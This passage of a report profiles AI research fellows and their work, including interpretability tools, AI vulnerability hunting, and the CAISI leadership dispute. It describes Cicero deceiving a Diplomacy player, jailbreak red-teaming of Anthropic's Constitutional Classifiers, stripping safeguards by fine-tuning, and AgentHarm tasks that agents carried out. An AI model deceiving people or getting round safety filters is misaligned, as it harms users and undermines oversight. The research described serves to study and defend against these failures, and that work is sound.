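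In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies until the government takes the lead.

Gomez has his own interests in this dispute. Cohere tells customers that they should not depend on a few American companies, and rules written by those companies could shut it out. But a slowdown at the frontier would give Cohere time to catch up, so his opposition does not simply follow from its financial interests. His view of the risks also predates the dispute. In 2023, he told the *Guardian* that researchers should study threats to humanity's existence but that the subject could distract politicians from more immediate harms. The Canadian investment, announced six weeks after the essay, complicates his position because Canada will both make rules for AI companies and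 own part of one.

### Julius Adebayo and Guide Labs

Adebayo's company grew much more directly out of his research. His fellowship profile describes work at MIT on making machine learning systems robust and reliable, and an earlier interest in their bias and interpretability. He had recently shown that some popular tools for explaining models were unreliable.

That work is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. If the map explains the model, it should change when the model does. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, destroying what it had learned. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, leaving nothing sensible to learn. Some methods passed, but two, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM,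 produced nearly the same maps as before. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects, so they could look convincing to a person but explain little about the model.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task could explain part of this result. If the object is the only thing in the picture, maps from very different models may all highlight it. The objection weakens the case against particular methods, but the basic worry remains that a plausible map may not be faithful.

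During the fellowship, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on misleading clues and tested whether explanation methods would reveal this. They reported in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) that the methods did poorly when the user did not already know which clue to look for, especially if the clue was hard to see, like a blurred background. One of the three kinds of method they tested explained models in terms of human concepts. If explanations added afterwards are unreliable, the obvious alternative is to build a model that is understandable from the start.

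To do that, Adebayo founded Guide Labs in San Francisco with Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, its chief science officer. The two had earlier worked together on language models for protein design that route their predictions through known biological properties. On 23 February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with public weights.

#### How Steerling works

An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, then uses that list to score every possible next word. No single number has a fixed meaning, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the list represents. Steerling adds a layer of concepts in between:

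1. Before training, other AI models help label the training text with concepts that people can recognize, such as a topic or a tone.
2. During training, the model learns to build its internal list out of about 33,000 of these known concepts and about 100,000 others that it finds for itself. A remainder holds whatever the concepts miss.
3. The model scores each possible word by adding up the contributions of the concepts and the remainder.

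Because the last step is simple addition, the score for a word *w* splits exactly into parts:

score(*w*) = Σ *aₖ* · *sₖ*(*w*) + *r*(*w*)

Here *aₖ* is how active concept *k* is, *sₖ*(*w*) is how strongly that concept favours the word, and *r*(*w*) is the remainder's share. Suppose the word "court" gets 2.0 points from a concept for law, 0.5 from one for sport and 0.3 from the remainder, for a total of 2.8. A user can turn off the law concept without retraining the model. This lowers the score to 0.8, and the user can see why the model now prefers a different word. Guide Labs can also trace outputs to parts of the prompt and to training data.

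Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and reported that it performed in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much text. On text held back from training, the concepts accounted for more than 84% of the contributions to the model's output. Given one passage that contains a known concept and one that does not, the model would rank the passage with the concept higher about 96% of the time.

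These results counter the common objection that a model people can understand must be much worse at its job, but other objections remain. The sum explains how concepts produce a word, but the network that decides which concepts are active is as hard to interpret as any other. The concepts the model learns on its own have no names, so someone has to interpret them afterwards, which brings back some of the difficulty Adebayo wanted to avoid. A concept labelled "law" might also carry information unrelated to law. Researchers could test for this with an approach like his own sanity checks, altering what the model has learned and seeing whether its explanations change to match.

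The other limit is that Steerling is far smaller than the leading models. The labelling also adds work before training starts. Guide Labs said at the release that it planned a larger model and paid access for customers. Whether the method still works on frontier models matters a good deal for safety, because people most need to understand the most capable models.

### Stanislav Fort and AISLE

According to his profile, Fort was a Stanford student trying to build a scientific understanding of deep learning, with applications in physics. In his papers, he studied, for example, why combining separately trained networks improves predictions, and how well a network can detect inputs unlike anything in its training data. He later worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of this work was about computer security, so AISLE is a change of subject, though it continues his long-standing interest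 in how systems fail.

He founded AISLE in 2024 with Ondrej Vlcek and Jaya Baloo, who had been chief executive and head of security at the antivirus company Avast. AISLE's software looks for unreported flaws in other people's programs. It analyses large codebases with AI models, checks whether each suspected flaw is real, and helps repair those that are. Checking is essential because volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software, and false alarms waste their time. The maintainers review the findings before accepting them.

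In its October 2026 announcement, Cohere credited AISLE with finding more than 500 new security flaws in more than 100 codebases during AISLE's first year of public operation. Each has a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of security flaws. AISLE found all 12 flaws fixed in the January 2026 security release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. One audit of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, led to 24 CVEs, 18 of which came out with a single curl release.

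These are unusually good measures of an AI company's work because outside experts had to accept each flaw, but they do not measure how much danger AISLE removed. OpenSSL rated only one of the 12 January flaws as high severity and ten as low. A flaw also stays dangerous until users install the fix, and publishing it shows attackers where to look.

Fort argues that finding software flaws depends as much on the system around a model as on the model itself. In April 2026, he gave eight smaller models the pieces of code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to show off its Mythos model. All eight spotted the most prominent flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. The test was much easier than searching a whole codebase, because choosing the right few lines out of millions is a large part of the work. But it supports his narrower claim that a company with good search and checking tools can do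 much of this work with cheap models. If so, attackers can too, and withholding the strongest models will protect less software than the models' makers hope.

#### The sale to Cohere

Cohere announced on 15 October 2026 that it planned to buy AISLE. Deschamps (2026), in *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*, described the agreement as a letter of intent and said Cohere had not immediately revealed the price. The purchase closed by 13 November, and again no price was published. AISLE's 50 employees joined Cohere, and AISLE's Prague office is becoming Cohere's global centre for AI security.

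Fort became vice president for AI security at Cohere, which is headed by another fellow. He leads AI security research and works with the teams that train Cohere's main models. Vlcek runs a new business called Cohere Cyber, and Baloo became Cohere's first chief information security officer.

Cohere said it made the deal because its customers want protection for sensitive systems and because it thinks security problems, whose answers are easy to check, could help train better models. Gomez and Fort won fellowships a year apart, and Open Philanthropy planned regular gatherings where they could have met. Neither company has credited the fellowship with bringing them together.

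### Cody Coleman and Jared Quincy Davis

Coleman co-founded Coactive AI with Will Gaviria Rojas in 2021, the year after his award, and became its chief executive. The company's software lets businesses search large collections of images and video by their content, without having staff tag every item first. His profile describes research at Stanford on making machine learning cheaper. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, which he wrote with colleagues, outlines something close to Coactive's product: a method for finding a few relevant pictures among billions. At each step, the method examines only the pictures most similar to those a user has already labelled, which cut the computation by up to a thousandfold with similar accuracy. Coactive raised $30 million in 2024 and sells mainly to media companies and other businesses with large archives.

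Davis, a 2021 fellow and Stanford doctoral student who had worked at DeepMind, founded Foundry in 2022. The company announced $80 million in funding in 2024 and became Mithril in 2025. It rents out the specialized chips that AI needs. Organizations often reserve chips for long periods and leave some idle, so Mithril lets other customers bid for the spare capacity, though a higher bidder may displace them. This suits work that can pause and resume, such as many training runs, but not a service that must answer users at once. Davis had also worked on efficiency as a researcher, co-authoring *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020), which reduced the computation that transformers need for long texts. Cheaper computing helps universities and small companies study AI, including its safety, but it helps anyone else who wants to build powerful systems just as much.

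## Fellows who lead without having founded

### Collin Burns and the federal testing centre

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a 2021 fellow, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre tests the most capable AI models and works on technical standards for them. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Burns was out within days, and news reports disagree about whether he ever started.

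His research suited the job. His fellowship profile describes an incoming Berkeley student who wanted to make AI systems more trustworthy. The next year, Burns and colleagues released *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which starts from a problem that any tester has: a model's answers may not reflect what it has learned. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and recorded the model's internal numbers for both. They then trained a small probe *p* to turn those numbers into a probability that the statement is true, without telling it any correct answers. The probe had to make this quantity small:

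[*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

The first part penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes uncertainty. A probe that gives 0.5 to both statements gets a penalty of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.01. On average, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind objected in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many things besides truth fit the formula. When they added irrelevant words to the statements, the probe sometimes tracked those words instead.

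#### Did he hold the post?

The *Washington Post*'s Ian Duncan, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House pushed Burns out after four days on the job. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the *Post* said officials asked him to resign once the White House realized he had worked at Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

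The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a different version. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. Her sources were also unnamed. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his "willingness to serve", which sounds like thanks to someone who never took office, and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department's spokesman confirmed Fall's selection, but the statement Mitchell quotes doesn't mention Burns. According to a note at the end, an earlier version of the story had Burns leaving CAISI, so the Daily Signal changed its account on this point. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, repeated the onboarding version in July.

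Other outlets mostly agree with the *Post*, but they add little independent evidence. MeriTalk counts Burns as a director who resigned and takes the details from the *Post*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that the centre's director "was hired and then fired within days", but it doesn't name him or give a source.

The two versions may describe the same week. New employees often spend their first days on paperwork, so Burns could have been four days into the job and still onboarding. The reports differ more seriously about why Burns lost the job. The *Post*'s explanation fits the politics of the time, and it is more plausible if Commerce chose Burns without consulting the White House. There is some evidence that the two coordinated poorly, though it doesn't prove why Burns lost the job. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move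 to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months before October, which would be around the time Burns left. A White House official also complained of coordination problems with Commerce.

Burns probably started work, but confirming that would require a record of his appointment. Either way, he had no time to direct anything, so it is more accurate to call him a fellow chosen to head an organization than a former head.

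Fall resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, became acting director. By 8 November, the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent leader, according to ABC News.

### Group leaders inside AI companies

Noam Brown (2018 class) and Ethan Perez (2020) have led research at companies they did not start. Brown worked at Facebook's AI laboratory before joining OpenAI in 2023, where he worked on models that reason at length before answering. Perez was leading safety research at Anthropic in 2025.

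#### Noam Brown and Cicero

Brown's fellowship profile says that he worked on algorithmic trading and at the Federal Reserve before his doctorate, and that he studied strategy in games where players can't see everything. He later helped lead the team at Meta that built Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private, make alliances and often break them. A program that learns only by playing copies of itself can develop habits that human partners don't understand, so Cicero had to play well while staying close to how people play. Its planning method gives each possible move *a* a probability proportional to

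*h*(*a*) · exp(*v*(*a*) / *λ*)

where *h*(*a*) is how often a person would make the move, *v*(*a*) is how much the move is expected to help, and *λ* sets how closely to imitate people. Suppose people choose a safe move worth 1 point 80% of the time and a bold move worth 2 points 20% of the time. With *λ* at 1, the program makes the bold move about 40% of the time. With *λ* at 0.25, it does so about 93% of the time. Cicero used the moves it planned to steer a language model that wrote its messages to other players.

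Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online Diplomacy league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of people who had played more than one game. Meta's researchers had tried to make its messages honest, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI Deception* that it still deceived people when its plans called for it. In one game, it planned with Germany to attack England and then offered England its support. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, so this is weak evidence of how a system would behave elsewhere.

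#### Ethan Perez and the classifiers around Claude

When Perez won his fellowship, Open Philanthropy described his interest in training AI to answer questions that people cannot. At Anthropic, he worked on a more immediate problem, stopping people from tricking a model into giving dangerous help. He was the senior author of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and Jesse Mu, a 2021 fellow, was also on the team. Their system works in three steps:

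1. Researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A recipe for mustard is allowed, for example, and one for mustard gas is not.
2. A language model uses the list to write a large number of example requests and answers, including disguised ones.
3. The researchers train two filters on these examples. One checks what the user asks, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

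In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated total of at least 3,000 hours looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but that version also refused too many harmless requests. A revised version let through 4.4% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 86% for the unprotected model. Its refusal rate on ordinary traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher, and it needed about 24% more computing. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a method that worked on every question.

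The filters make misuse much harder but don't rule it out. FAR.AI's STACK attack later got past similar layered defences. Anthropic added classifiers of this kind to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the work reached a widely used product within months.

### University and institute groups

Many more fellows became academics. Peter Henderson (2020) was already working on law and government as a student, according to Open Philanthropy, and now has posts at Princeton in computer science and public affairs. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Henderson and colleagues tested whether a model's safeguards survive extra training by customers, a service that several developers sell. They removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. A regulator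 who tests only the original model could therefore miss the version that people use.

Henderson also co-wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Many companies' terms of use forbid the probing that safety research needs, and researchers who do it risk losing their accounts. Companies might reasonably worry that attackers would pose as researchers, so someone has to decide who is acting in good faith. Henderson and his colleagues suggested giving part of that job to independent reviewers.

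In 2025, Maksym Andriushchenko (2022) set up an AI safety group at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. His fellowship profile mentions RobustBench, a shared test of how well image classifiers resist attack. He later applied the same approach to AI agents. *AgentHarm* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues before starting the group, contains 110 harmful multi-step tasks, such as finding someone to forge a document and contacting them. Several leading models carried out many of the tasks without any trickery, and a simple attack written for chatbots made agents more compliant while leaving them able to do the work. The test uses simulated tools, so it is safe to run, but its tasks are easier than the real crimes would be.

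Tan Zhi-Xuan (2021), who joined the National University of Singapore, questions what AI should be aligned with. Their fellowship profile describes research on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong target, because people's choices are an unreliable guide to what they value and adding up everyone's preferences hides disagreements. They propose holding each system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects. This avoids the need for a single formula for human values. But the negotiators may have unequal power, and it is harder to train a model on a negotiated standard than on millions of ratings.

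### The other fellows' posts

The table covers all 33 fellows other than the eight founders. It gives each person's last known workplace, in most cases as of 2025. Researchers in this field change jobs often, so the entries, including those for Brown and Perez, may be out of date as of December 2026.

| Last known workplace | Fellows (class) |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | Aditi Raghunathan (2018), Andrew Ilyas (2019), Max Simchowitz (2019) |
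| Princeton University | Ruth Fong (2018), Lydia T. Liu (2019), Peter Henderson (2020) |
| University of Toronto | Chris Maddison (2018), Zhijing Jin (2022) |
| Other universities and institutes | Jon Gauthier (2018), University of California, San Francisco; Siddharth Karamcheti (2019), Georgia Tech; Leqi Liu (2020), University of Texas at Austin; Tan Zhi-Xuan (2021), National University of Singapore; Maksym Andriushchenko (2022), ELLIS Institute Tübingen |
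| Anthropic | Alex Tamkin (2020), Ethan Perez (2020), Jesse Mu (2021), Johannes Treutlein (2022) |
| Google DeepMind | Clare Lyle (2020), Erik Jenner (2022) |
| Other companies and nonprofits | Felix Berkenkamp (2018), Bosch; Noam Brown (2018), OpenAI; Smitha Milli (2019), Meta; Dami Choi (2020), Transluce |
| Not found | Michael Janner (2018), Frances Ding (2020), Collin Burns (2021, after CAISI), Meena Jagadeesan (2021), Cassidy Laidlaw (2022), Cynthia Chen (2022), Daniel Kunin (2022), Lauro Langosco (2022), Qian Huang (2022), Usman Anwar (2022) |

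Of the 23 fellows with a known workplace, 13 were at universities or research institutes. Most of the 13 hold posts that normally involve leading a research group, though Gauthier went to San Francisco as a postdoctoral researcher and Fong mainly teaches. The count of eight founders is a minimum, because ten fellows' current posts are unknown and some of the others may have started something on the side.

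### Directing a team and heading an organization

A head is responsible for an organization's whole budget, but may have little say over its size. The federal centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News. Unlike Aidan Gomez at Cohere, its director can't raise more from investors. A team leader at a large company doesn't have to raise money and may have far more computing power than a nonprofit could afford, but the company can move those resources to another project. Professors are closer to heads in this respect, since they usually have to win grants to pay their students.

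Heads also have more control over hiring, since they can decide what kinds of staff their organization needs. Perez could build a team at Anthropic, but only with as many posts as the company approved. But a head's own position can be very insecure. Officials above Burns could replace him in days, whereas a tenured professor is hard to dismiss. A founder may be safer than an appointed head, depending on who controls the board.

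The largest difference is probably in how freely they can speak publicly. Dan Hendrycks could use the Center for AI Safety to campaign against Anthropic, and Gomez could publish his case against a slowdown on Cohere's website. A team leader can speak publicly too, but would struggle to campaign against their employer and keep the job. Henderson can criticize companies' terms of use because none of those companies controls the university that employs him.

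The federal centre's director should have an influential public voice, but only if the government lets the centre publish. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems. By then, Anthropic had publicly described one of the centre's assessments. Mitchell quotes the company as saying the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Without a published report, outsiders can't check the company's account against the centre's findings.
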